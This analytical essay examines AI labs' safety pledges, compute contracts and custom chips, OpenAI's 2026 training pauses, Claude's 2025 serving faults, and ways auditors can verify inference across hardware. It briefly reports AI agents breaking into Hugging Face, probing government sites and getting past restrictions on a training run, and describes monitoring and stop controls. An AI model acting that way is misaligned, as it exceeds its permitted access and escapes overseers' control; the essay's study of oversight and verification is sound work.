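Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It included a promise to pause the training of more powerful models if Anthropic's safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped that promise as a unilateral commitment. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and most of the stricter measures are among the recommendations for the industry. Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if it believes both that it leads the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

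Anthropic mainly argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models. The company also said that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model was dangerous, that governments had become less willing to regulate, and that one company could not achieve the strongest security measures alone.

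Race models partly support this argument. It is less convincing as a reason for dropping the promise completely, because Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

Other critics see the change as a sign of what Anthropic will do when pausing matters most. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow down on its own. He also thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a LessWrong essay, instead argues that Anthropic intends to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use up its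 lead doing safety research. The essay's main doubt is that this lead will probably be less than a month.

If that estimate is right, twelve days would use up at least 40% of Anthropic's lead, which may matter far more to the company than $0.5 billion or even $2 billion. The question is becoming urgent, since Anthropic warned investors in November that it "may imminently" reach the point at which AI dramatically accelerates its own research, a threshold that triggers extra requirements under its safety policy.

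There is no evidence that the compute contracts caused Anthropic to drop its promise, although both came within a year. Anthropic didn't give the contracts as a reason, and most of the spending commitments came later. It signed the Google contract in March 2026, the Amazon contract in April and the first SpaceX deal in May. The contracts may still have influenced the decision, because Anthropic had already announced large purchases from Google and Microsoft in the autumn of 2025 and was probably negotiating others in February. The influence could also have gone the other way, since Anthropic may have found it easier to sign contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars once it no longer had to promise that it might stop.

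The contracts make the decision harder to reverse. If Anthropic made a new promise to pause alone, it would have to explain the cost to its shareholders, lenders and suppliers, several of which are the same companies. Its structure gives it some protection, because the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters and an independent trust elects most of the board, but neither the founders nor the trust can cancel the minimum payments.

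### A chip of its own

Anthropic announced on 5 August 2026 that it was building a team to design custom chips for Claude, confirming a plan the press had reported in April. The Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic builds custom AI chip team amid hardware shortages* reports that Anthropic was hiring hardware and software engineers to design chips and models together, so that Claude would run faster and more efficiently. Wang's *Anthropic builds in-house chip design team* (2026) says the company was responding to a shortage of processors.

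By November the team had 15 people, who used Claude for parts of the engineering. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discusses Claude’s Role in Its Custom Chip Engineering* (2026) mentions an estimate that this could make design faster than at Nvidia or AMD, but doesn't treat it as established. Chip design usually takes thousands of engineers, so 15 people can't do the whole job without a partner such as Broadcom, unless Claude is far better at it than any earlier tool. Anthropic had a reason to be optimistic in public, since it was presenting Claude's chip-design skills to investors at the time, according to The Information's *Anthropic Touts Claude’s Chip Design Skills to IPO Investors*.

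A successful chip would save Anthropic part of the profit margin it pays to Google, Amazon and Nvidia. The chip would also improve Anthropic's bargaining position, because suppliers treat a customer with an alternative more carefully. Anthropic could also keep to itself new ideas about fitting models to hardware, whereas its work on Trainium goes into a chip that OpenAI also uses.

An Anthropic chip would do much less to ease the shortage, because it would need the same foundry and the same scarce memory as everyone else's. Google spent 15 months on its first TPU and OpenAI spent about nine on its first chip, so a design started in August 2026 would probably reach data centres in the second half of 2027 at the earliest, and large numbers would take longer.

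A chip that Anthropic kept for its own use would also not make it cheaper to pause training, because idle chips would earn nothing towards the cost of designing them. An inference chip would be less of a problem, since it would keep serving customers during the pause. Anthropic has talked about running Claude faster, which suggests an inference chip, but it has not said which kind it will build.

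Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its promise would also remain, since rivals would keep training models no matter which chips Claude ran on. If Anthropic moved work from TPUs or Trainium to its own chip, it would still owe Google and Amazon their minimum payments until 2033 and 2036. It would save money only on work above those minimums, so for several years its own chip could do little more than add to what it buys from its competitors.

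## OpenAI designs its own chip

OpenAI is well ahead of Anthropic in building its own chip, and finished its first design in November 2025. While that chip was still in the laboratory, OpenAI twice stopped training its strongest models for safety reasons.

### From Microsoft's GPUs to Jalapeño

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. In 2020 it described a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs that it had built for OpenAI. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusivity but kept a right of first refusal to supply new capacity. It gave up that right in October 2025, when OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

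OpenAI signed contracts with Oracle, CoreWeave and others, but they mostly offered the same chips. According to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip*, OpenAI used Nvidia chips almost exclusively until it recently began running some models on chips from the American company Cerebras. Its later plan to buy Google's TPUs would add another supplier.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Broadcom announced a plan to install 10 gigawatts of accelerators designed by OpenAI by the end of 2029. OpenAI unveiled the first, Jalapeño, on 24 June 2026. OpenAI did the core design, Broadcom turned it into a chip that a factory can make and supplied the networking, and the electronics manufacturer Celestica worked on the boards and racks.

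OpenAI says the chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out, when engineers send the finished design to the factory. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, starting in mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team. Both counts can be right if hiring and planning took the first seven months. Neither includes volume manufacturing, most of which Shan and colleagues expect at the end of 2027. A developer that starts hiring chip designers today may therefore wait more than three years for a large saving.

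OpenAI credits its own models with some of the speed. It told Shan and colleagues that AI assistance shrank two kinds of arithmetic circuit by 8% and 10%, but did not fully explain the conditions behind those figures. The evidence from software is stronger. A new chip needs its own kernels, which usually take specialists a long time to write. When OpenAI tested DeepSeek's models on Jalapeño, it had no kernels for one technique those models use. Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, wrote working ones without help from the kernel engineers. If Codex can keep doing this, Nvidia's long head start in software will protect it less, and labs with the best coding models will find it easiest to leave Nvidia.

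*OpenAI Picked Broadcom for Its First Custom AI Chip* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors in September that the company was on track to install 1.3 gigawatts of OpenAI's chips in 2027 and could install more than five in 2028. A Jalapeño system has 128 chips and draws roughly 160 kilowatts, so 1.3 gigawatts is about a million chips. That should be more than enough to recover the cost of the design, though Broadcom is already working on the third generation.

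OpenAI disclosed in September that it was also working with Samsung on future chips, without saying what Samsung would do. Samsung makes memory, designs chips and manufactures chips for other companies. Shan and colleagues think Samsung probably supplies Jalapeño's memory already. Ehsan argues that only a contract to design Jalapeño's successor would really threaten Broadcom. A second partner could reduce OpenAI's dependence on Broadcom.

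### What SemiAnalysis saw in the lab

In June OpenAI said only that Jalapeño's performance per watt would be "substantially better" than the best existing chips'. In August it invited SemiAnalysis to its laboratory to watch the chip run InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's set of speed tests. Shan and colleagues say that OpenAI cares most about performance per watt because its data centres are limited by electrical power more than by money or floor space.

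Jalapeño saves power by moving data less. Its grid of multipliers works much like the TPU's, and each group of cores has its own nearby slice of memory. It can use smaller grids than the TPU, so it wastes less capacity when a model's tables don't fit the hardware neatly.

The improved version of Jalapeño now at the factory can do 13.4 quadrillion low-precision operations a second on 700 watts. Nvidia's newest chip, Rubin, does 17.5 quadrillion per compute die on 900 to 1,150 watts. Their peak efficiency is therefore similar, at about 19 trillion operations a second per watt for Jalapeño and 15 to 19 trillion for Rubin. OpenAI's claimed advantage depends mostly on how close real programs get to those peaks.

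In the tests, Jalapeño produced more tokens per megawatt than Nvidia's previous generation, Blackwell, in almost every setting. It also beat the best public results for Rubin, which were from July. Jalapeño and Rubin produced about the same number of tokens per dollar. Nvidia's results used a technique that guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them, which Shan and colleagues say cuts the cost of a token by a factor of three to five. Jalapeño was tested without it, so its costs could fall further.

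All the numbers came from OpenAI. Shan and colleagues watched InferenceX runs in person but did not run the full set. The published tests used single exchanges with about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Shan and colleagues prefer AgentX, which is closer to real use because it tests long, multi-turn conversations, but they had seen no AgentX results for Jalapeño. The models tested were also smaller and older than the best open ones, and the chips were engineering samples.

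They did confirm that the models' scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were about the same on Jalapeño as on Nvidia's chips. This basic check of whether the chip computes correctly would miss subtler faults. The visit is good evidence that Jalapeño works, but much weaker evidence that it will beat Rubin in a busy data centre.

### A captive chip, except for Microsoft

TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study them, describes Jalapeño as "captive silicon and inference only" in its commentary *OpenAI Jalapeño*. Keeping the chip for its own use seems to be a business choice by OpenAI, since the chip can run other companies' models. OpenAI ran the Chinese models DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5 on it during the SemiAnalysis visit. But OpenAI has more demand than compute, and no established cloud business through which to rent out chips. It also wrote much of the chip's software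 for its own engineers.

TechInsights expects OpenAI to use Jalapeño for new or very popular models and to leave many older ones on their current hardware, because business customers build products around a particular model and want it to keep working. OpenAI would still rely on Nvidia for training. The chip would lower the cost of answering users and give OpenAI leverage in price negotiations with Nvidia.

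Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's chip programme, told reporters that Jalapeño "gives OpenAI full stack control". The stack includes the chip, its kernels, memory, networking, the software that schedules work, and the product itself. OpenAI wants to adjust each layer to suit the others. In its June announcement, the company described a cycle in which efficient hardware leads to better models and products, which bring in revenue for the next generation of hardware.

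OpenAI named speed, reliability and price as the benefits of this control and did not mention safety. That is normal for a product announcement, but it suggests OpenAI planned to put the savings toward those benefits rather than safety. In the race model of Jensen and colleagues, a player that spends all its savings on performance becomes less safe whenever better performance makes safety harder to achieve. OpenAI's control is also limited, because it still needs partners to make and house the chip.

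One of those partners, Microsoft, has a claim on the design. It owned about 27% of OpenAI after the October 2025 agreement, which also licensed OpenAI's models and products to it until 2032. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a podcast interview the following month that Microsoft had access to all of OpenAI's work on chips and computing systems, except consumer devices. He said Microsoft would first build the systems for OpenAI and then extend them for its own use. The contract is not public, so it is unclear how far these rights go or when they end.

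Microsoft has its own chip, Maia, which it announced in November 2023. The second version, Maia 200, followed in January 2026. Microsoft said the new chip did 30% more work per dollar than its newest existing hardware and would run OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Shan and colleagues, however, cite Microsoft as a company whose chip programme has not succeeded after years of trying. If they are right, the rights to OpenAI's designs could be worth a great deal to Microsoft.

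Microsoft also builds its own models, so OpenAI's engineering may benefit a competitor, as with Anthropic's work on Trainium. The more Microsoft uses these rights, the less of the cost advantage OpenAI can keep to itself.

### Two different promises of 20%

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. No other promise by a frontier developer had set aside a specific share of its chips for safety research.

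Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that its research had become harder and harder to do. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs and that the team's allocation had never come close to 20%. The sources also said OpenAI had never made clear how to count the 20%, which could have meant a fifth of the 2023 compute every year or a fifth spread over the four years. The sources were anonymous, but Leike's public complaint supports their main claim that the team was short of compute.

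The pledge was smaller than it sounded, because it was a share of the compute OpenAI had in 2023. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI's capacity had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. A fifth of 0.2 gigawatts is 0.04, or about 2% of the capacity in 2025. Under the less generous reading, the team was due 0.01 gigawatts a year, or about 0.5%. (The compute "secured" in 2023 may have included chips on order, which would make both figures somewhat higher.)

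OpenAI could have kept the promise by giving up very little of its later growth, so the price of chips is a poor explanation for breaking it. More likely, the team had to ask for GPUs that other teams also wanted, and it lost. Google's researchers had the same trouble in 2026, even though Google had had cheap TPUs for a decade. A custom chip would have added to OpenAI's supply, but managers would still have decided who used it.

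*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) estimates that monitoring OpenAI's models takes about 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. Detectors check the monitored model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger models, which examine the monitored model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools whenever the model is at least as capable as its Sol model, and whenever its newer Astra model uses tools.

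This 20% is overhead on running models, whereas the 2023 pledge was a research budget. If monitored inference made up 30% of OpenAI's compute (an invented figure), monitoring would add compute equal to 6% of the total. The overhead grows as OpenAI runs more monitored work, so the safeguard doesn't shrink relative to the company as the pledge did. Managers also can't give the compute to another team without breaking the rule. OpenAI says it won't charge customers for the overhead, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

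A more efficient chip could offset the overhead of such a safeguard. At fixed power, a 20% overhead reduces useful work to 1/1.2, or about 83%. Shan and colleagues report that the improved version of Jalapeño does roughly 25% more work per watt than the samples they saw. With that gain, OpenAI could run the safeguard and still do about 4% more useful work than before (1.25/1.2 ≈ 1.04). It could instead use the entire 25% to serve more customers or build stronger models. OpenAI has not replaced its Superalignment pledge with a new promise of a fixed share of compute, and said in August only that it would keep investing "aggressively" in alignment research.

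### The August and September pauses

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for a dangerous ability, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. Before a model reaches that threshold, safeguards are usually a condition for release. An internal group recommends what to do, and OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its advice, with a board committee overseeing them.

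The rule soon mattered. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and on 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. (It confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.) On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and its developer adjusts it according to how well it did. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer.

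*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued during the pause. OpenAI restarted the paused work piece by piece as it moved each job into a more secure environment, starting with safety and alignment research. It took an emergency to put its safety researchers ahead of others in the queue for a few weeks, the reverse of what Leike described in 2024.

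The second pause was broader. On 20 September an AI agent got past the restrictions OpenAI had placed on a training run. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It resumed on 1 October. The full halt may have lasted only about six days, since Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) dates the decision to 25 September. The halt did not cover less capable models, so they could keep answering customers.

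OpenAI has not said how much either pause cost. In August it wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", which covered the security work as well as the pause. Experts told Forlini that the compute for investigating the Hugging Face attack had probably cost $4 million to $15 million, but that estimate doesn't include the value of the training OpenAI gave up. In November OpenAI said the pause in training and evaluation had a competitive cost, again without giving a figure.

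Before the September incident, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed a coordinated pause with other labs at a staff meeting, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). But OpenAI paused first and alone later that month. Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for such a pause, according to *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026).

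### Whether owning a chip mattered

Jalapeño can't have directly made either pause easier or harder, because it existed only as engineering samples and OpenAI did its training on GPUs in other companies' data centres. If those contracts required payment regardless of use, OpenAI had to keep paying during the pauses, as Anthropic would. OpenAI has not published the terms.

OpenAI had a good use for idle GPUs. Just over a week before the September incident, it had stopped accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, its $200 plan, because heavy use of Astra had left it short of compute. Switching machines from training to inference would have eased that shortage and made the pause cost less than leaving them idle. It is not known how many it switched, if any. Still, the shortage is probably a better clue to the pause's financial cost than who owned the chips.

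OpenAI paused twice while renting nearly all its chips, which is some evidence that a developer can afford to stop without owning them. But both pauses were short and followed embarrassing incidents, and OpenAI had no take-or-pay costs to recover on a chip of its own design. A chip owner or a renter might behave quite differently if the pause had to last six months.

If OpenAI has several gigawatts of Jalapeño by 2028, most of the chips should keep serving customers during a pause in training. But Jalapeño may also be able to do part of the work of reinforcement learning, because much of the compute goes to generating the model's attempts, which is inference. OpenAI told Axios it was considering the chip for training too. If OpenAI did use Jalapeño for training, a pause would idle captive chips, and OpenAI would have a stronger financial reason to restart if too few customers were waiting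 to use them.

Owning the chip could matter more for the cost of running safety measures. Monitoring is mostly inference, which Jalapeño was built for, and a cheaper monitor is easier to keep running. That benefit would come gradually and be hard for outsiders to see.

### New rules for training runs

OpenAI's newer commitments mostly set conditions on training runs. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September during the pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Google requires a safety case before release, while OpenAI's proposal would apply the idea during training. The paper calls full safety cases an aspiration because AI is harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

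In October OpenAI said it would no longer give frontier models internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). On 9 November it introduced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads. On 18 November it set out its rules for research, internal use and public release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and a research job's model output stops within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

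OpenAI built these controls while it was training on rented GPUs. They did not need a custom chip, because stopping a job only requires control of the software that runs it. "Full stack control" might let OpenAI build stop mechanisms into later chips, but it has not given that as a reason for designing them.

Software that can stop a run in 35 seconds helps only if someone is willing to use it. OpenAI has brought four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, into its offices to examine its models, safeguards and monitoring. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out procedures for settling disputes and publishing findings. This gives outsiders a better view of the evidence, but not the power to order a pause.

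On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that all developers prove their safeguards adequate before passing agreed levels of capability. OpenAI argued that a lab holding back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Anthropic had given a similar reason in February for dropping its promise to pause. OpenAI did not specify the first threshold or the evidence a lab would need to pass it. Until developers agree on both, each will decide for itself when to stop, including the company with the most to lose from stopping.

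## The same model on different chips

Anthropic aims to give users the same quality whether Claude runs on TPUs, Trainium or GPUs, but for about a month in 2025 it failed to. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published that September, traces users' complaints about quality to three separate faults, two of them on TPUs.

### Three faults in Claude

The routing fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for an upcoming version that could read a million tokens at once. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work among its servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so one misrouted message often led to more. About 30% of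 the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted. The share of requests misrouted was much lower on other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's and staying below 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic began deploying a fix on 4 September.

The corruption fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured the TPU servers for its own service. A change meant to speed up the servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. The answer to an English question might include a Thai greeting, and code sometimes contained obvious errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

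The compiler fault dates from December 2024. To write each token, Claude computes a probability for every possible next token, discards the unlikely ones and draws at random from the rest. Anthropic's engineers noticed that on TPUs the most likely token was sometimes discarded too. Claude computed these probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but XLA, Google's TPU compiler, converted some operations to 32 bits because the chip runs them faster that way. As an invented example, suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.5013. Around 0.5, the 16-bit format can only store values about 0.004 apart, so it records 0.5. If another step calculates a cut-off of 0.5013 in 32 bits, the token falls below it and is discarded. Anthropic added a workaround.

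On 25 or 26 August 2025 (it gives both dates), Anthropic removed the workaround and deployed new code that was supposed to solve the precision problem properly. The workaround had been hiding a worse problem. The code used a shortcut to find the most probable tokens quickly, and the shortcut was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable ones. Because of a bug in XLA, it sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain models and batch sizes (a batch is the group of requests that a chip processes together). The same code worked on an ordinary processor, and on TPUs the fault could come and go depending on whether debugging tools were on.

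Anthropic confirmed the compiler fault in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3 and Sonnet 4. It undid the change between 4 and 12 September and switched to an exact method that was slightly less efficient. It has published the share of affected requests for the routing fault only.

Anthropic's usual checks missed all three bugs. The company tests changes on benchmarks and safety evaluations, then releases them to a small group first. But Claude often recovers from a single wrong word, so the tests did not detect the problems users were seeing. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. Symptoms also differed between platforms, which made the complaints look random. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers did not immediately link them to that day's routine change. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the servers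 that answer customers.

The compiler fault partly reflects a drawback of using another company's chip, since Anthropic needed Google's engineers to repair XLA. A company that owned the chip, the compiler and the model might fix such a fault faster, but outsiders would then depend on that one company to tell them about it.

### An audit on the wrong server

Neither TPU fault affected Claude on Amazon's cloud. An auditor who tested it there in the last week of August 2025 could have written an accurate report that did not describe the Claude some of Anthropic's direct customers were getting. The two faults did not affect customers on Google's cloud either. An auditor would therefore need to know the software and settings on a server as well as the make of its chip.

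Anthropic described the faults as a loss of quality and did not discuss whether they changed how Claude handled dangerous requests. Some evidence suggests that changing server software can affect how a model handles them. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on the same type of GPU with six different inference engines, the programs that run trained models. One model's score on school mathematics ranged from 62% to 78%, and its vulnerability to prompts designed to get around its safety training varied by 8.9 percentage points.

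Those are the extreme cases. In 17 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the gap between the best and worst engine was below six points. Part of the gap came from default settings that a careful user can correct. Repeating the tests on a different Nvidia GPU gave similar gaps, so the engine seems to matter more than the choice between Nvidia chips.

An average can also hide changes in individual answers. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) reports that in most cases where engines disagreed widely, more answers changed than the difference in overall score suggested. For a very small Llama model, up to 48% of the answers on a test of stereotypes changed. This matters especially in safety testing, where an auditor may care about one dangerous answer in a thousand. Yet Pape and colleagues surveyed 35,000 machine-learning papers and found that researchers rarely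 say which engine they used.

### Why the answers differ

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then does the same after adding the second 4, and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips keep more digits, but they add up millions of products for every token and split the work into blocks for speed. The blocks depend on the chip, the software and the batch size.

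Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes the differences to how many requests share a batch, which changes with how many other people are using the server. People often attribute the differences to processors finishing their work in a random order, but the AI company found that a GPU repeating the same calculation gives exactly the same result.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines asked a Qwen model 1,000 times to describe the physicist Richard Feynman, with the model set to always pick the most likely token. It got 80 different answers. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition never depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were the same. On a smaller model, the change made a job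 that normally took 26 seconds take 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the method to a widely used open engine.

Rounding matters mostly when two tokens are nearly tied. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran each prompt 50 times alongside different sets of other prompts and recorded how far each token's probability moved. It moved by less than 0.01% for about 90% of the tokens they tracked, and by as much as 5% for about 1%. Almost all the movement was in tokens with middling probabilities. The pattern was nearly the same on three Nvidia GPUs and on Huawei's Ascend 910. These results show how consistent each chip is from run to run, but not whether different chips produce the same probabilities.

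Each kind of chip has its own circuits and default precision, so changing the chip adds further differences. Pazienza (2026), in *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction*, ran Google DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold 3 on two generations of TPU, three Nvidia GPUs and an ordinary processor, with the same weights and the same random numbers. Moving from one TPU generation to the next changed the top-ranked structure in 18% of 300 predictions, but the new structure was usually almost the same as the old one. Changing the platform made a correct prediction incorrect, or the reverse, in 3 to 4% of cases, compared with about 10% when the random numbers changed. With higher precision, all five accelerators agreed on nearly every prediction.

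Long chains of reasoning are more sensitive, since one different token early on can change everything after it. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which accuracy on a mathematics contest varied by up to 9% across 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, they specify the order of addition themselves and get bit-for-bit identical results from three generations of Nvidia GPU in the layers that do most of the arithmetic. They also report that when tests of one model ran past midnight, up to 38% of the prompts gave different answers on different GPUs because the date in the model's standard prompt had changed.

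These ordinary differences are mostly small and don't consistently make the model better or worse. A fault like the one in XLA makes it worse, and an auditor has to tell the two apart without having the developer's machines.

### Checks without the developer's machines

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that works because the random choice of a token can be reproduced. The engine generates random numbers from a starting value called a seed, adds them to the scores of the candidate tokens, and picks the token with the highest total. A checker with the same weights and seed should pick the same token, and in the paper's tests it did so more than 98% of the time. When the two picks differ, the checker compares their totals. Rounding could explain totals of 5.2 for the checker's token and 5.1 for the provider's, but if they were 5.2 and 2.0, something is probably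 wrong.

In the tests, 300 tokens were enough to tell almost perfectly whether a provider had secretly compressed the model's weights to four bits. The method also worked when the provider and the checker used different Nvidia GPUs, but with the largest model, the extra rounding noise between GPUs hid the smallest changes. These included a simulated fault that picked randomly between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time. Giving more weight to rare large gaps made that fault detectable again.

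DiFR requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on Claude. Anyone can use it on an open model, and Anthropic, where one of the paper's authors works, could use it to check its own servers.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, goes further and does without the GPU. Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, wrote a program that imitates every rounding step of four Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor. For the parts of a small Qwen model that Cankaya checked, it predicted the GPU's intermediate results exactly, including all 71 million values in one set of tests. The developer would have to record five things:

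- the model of chip
- the exact weights
- how it divided the model among chips
- the software versions
- the batch size at each step

Such a check is slow but does not need to cover everything. If a developer misreported 0.1% of its records, checking 3,200 records chosen at random would have a 96% chance (1 − 0.999^3200) of catching at least one false one. Cankaya estimates that tens to hundreds of ordinary processors would be enough, however much the developer computes. The method was designed for countries that don't trust each other, and so far it covers only inference on Nvidia chips. To extend it to TPUs, someone would have to work out how they round numbers, which a researcher could attempt on rented ones. For a captive chip, the owner would have to publish the details or let outsiders test it.

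A weaker check requires no access to the weights or the chip. Karvonen and colleagues describe a statistical test by Gao and colleagues (2025) that compares many answers from two sources and estimates whether the same model could have produced both. An outsider could use it to compare Claude on Amazon's cloud with Claude on Anthropic's own service. The test might have detected the corruption fault, but it would not have shown which service was faulty.

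An auditor with access to the weights may not need to repeat every safety test on every server. *Integral Probability Boundaries* (2026) estimates how far a served model could have drifted from the audited version across a class of tests at once, and tries the method on a Llama model with three serving set-ups.

### Captive chips, rented chips and chips for sale

Outsiders have the most freedom with chips they can buy. An auditor who buys Nvidia GPUs can keep the hardware and software fixed for years and doesn't need the developer's approval. Renting is cheaper for a short test, but the cloud company decides when to retire a chip or update its software. An auditor testing a Google model on TPUs also has to rent them from Google, at least until other clouds offer them in 2027. When a developer keeps a chip for its own use, as OpenAI does with Jalapeño, outsiders can test it only if invited,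 as Shan and colleagues were.

Google owns its chips, yet outsiders can use TPUs fairly easily. Pazienza paid list prices of $1.56 and $2.97 an hour for single TPUs, compared with $10.98 for Nvidia's H100, and had to add only seven lines to AlphaFold's code to run it on them. Since 2017 Google has also run the TPU Research Cloud, originally the TensorFlow Research Cloud, which lends TPUs to researchers for free and expects them to share their results. Google says the pool has more than 1,000 chips.

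The best-known open project to come out of it is Marin, which develops language models and is led from Stanford University. Its researchers publish their training data, code, weights and experiment records, including the failures. In May 2025 they released an 8-billion-parameter model, which they reported beat Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size on 14 of 19 benchmarks. They trained it on TPUs from the programme, switching to a different TPU generation partway through. Their training software, Levanter, can reproduce a run bit for bit on the same kind of TPU, even after interruptions. Outsiders can therefore check Marin by repeating the training itself, which no frontier developer allows.

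Google benefits from sharing TPUs with researchers, who may later become customers or employees and who write software that makes the chips more useful. Google also decides who gets access. The pool is about a thousandth of the million TPUs that Anthropic planned to use, so it can support research on small models but not the reproduction of a frontier model. Still, Marin is good evidence that a company can own its chips and widen access to them.

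Chinese developers are the opposite case, with public weights and scarce chips. Huawei makes both AI chips and models. In June 2025 it published the weights of two Pangu models, with software for running them on its Ascend chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of the DeepSeek-V4 models on a large Ascend cluster. Researchers outside China can download the weights, but Huawei sells most of its chips in China, and in May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using them anywhere could break American export rules.

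They can run the models on other hardware, with some effort. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes a port to a single server with four AMD accelerators of a 2021 design. The model has 284 billion parameters and stores many of them as 4-bit numbers, which the server has to unpack as it runs. Engineering work was needed to restore correct output as well as speed, but the server reached about 89 tokens a second for one user and 1,327 in total for 64 users.

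This lets outsiders test the model's abilities and its willingness to help with dangerous requests, but it does not show exactly what users of an Ascend service get. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) explains that vLLM, a popular engine for running models, runs on Ascend through a separate code base that replaces large parts of the original and supports only some of its features. In tests by Pape and colleagues, changing only the software moved scores by up to 16.6 points, so an audit on Nvidia chips could miss a problem in the Ascend version. Batch size may be a smaller source of variation for DeepSeek-V4, because its developers, according to Cankaya, describe code that gives the same result at any batch size.

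| Model and chip | Can outsiders get the chip? | Can they get the weights? | What they can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on TPUs, Trainium and GPUs | Yes | No | Answers only |
| OpenAI's frontier models on Jalapeño (planned) | No | No | Answers only |
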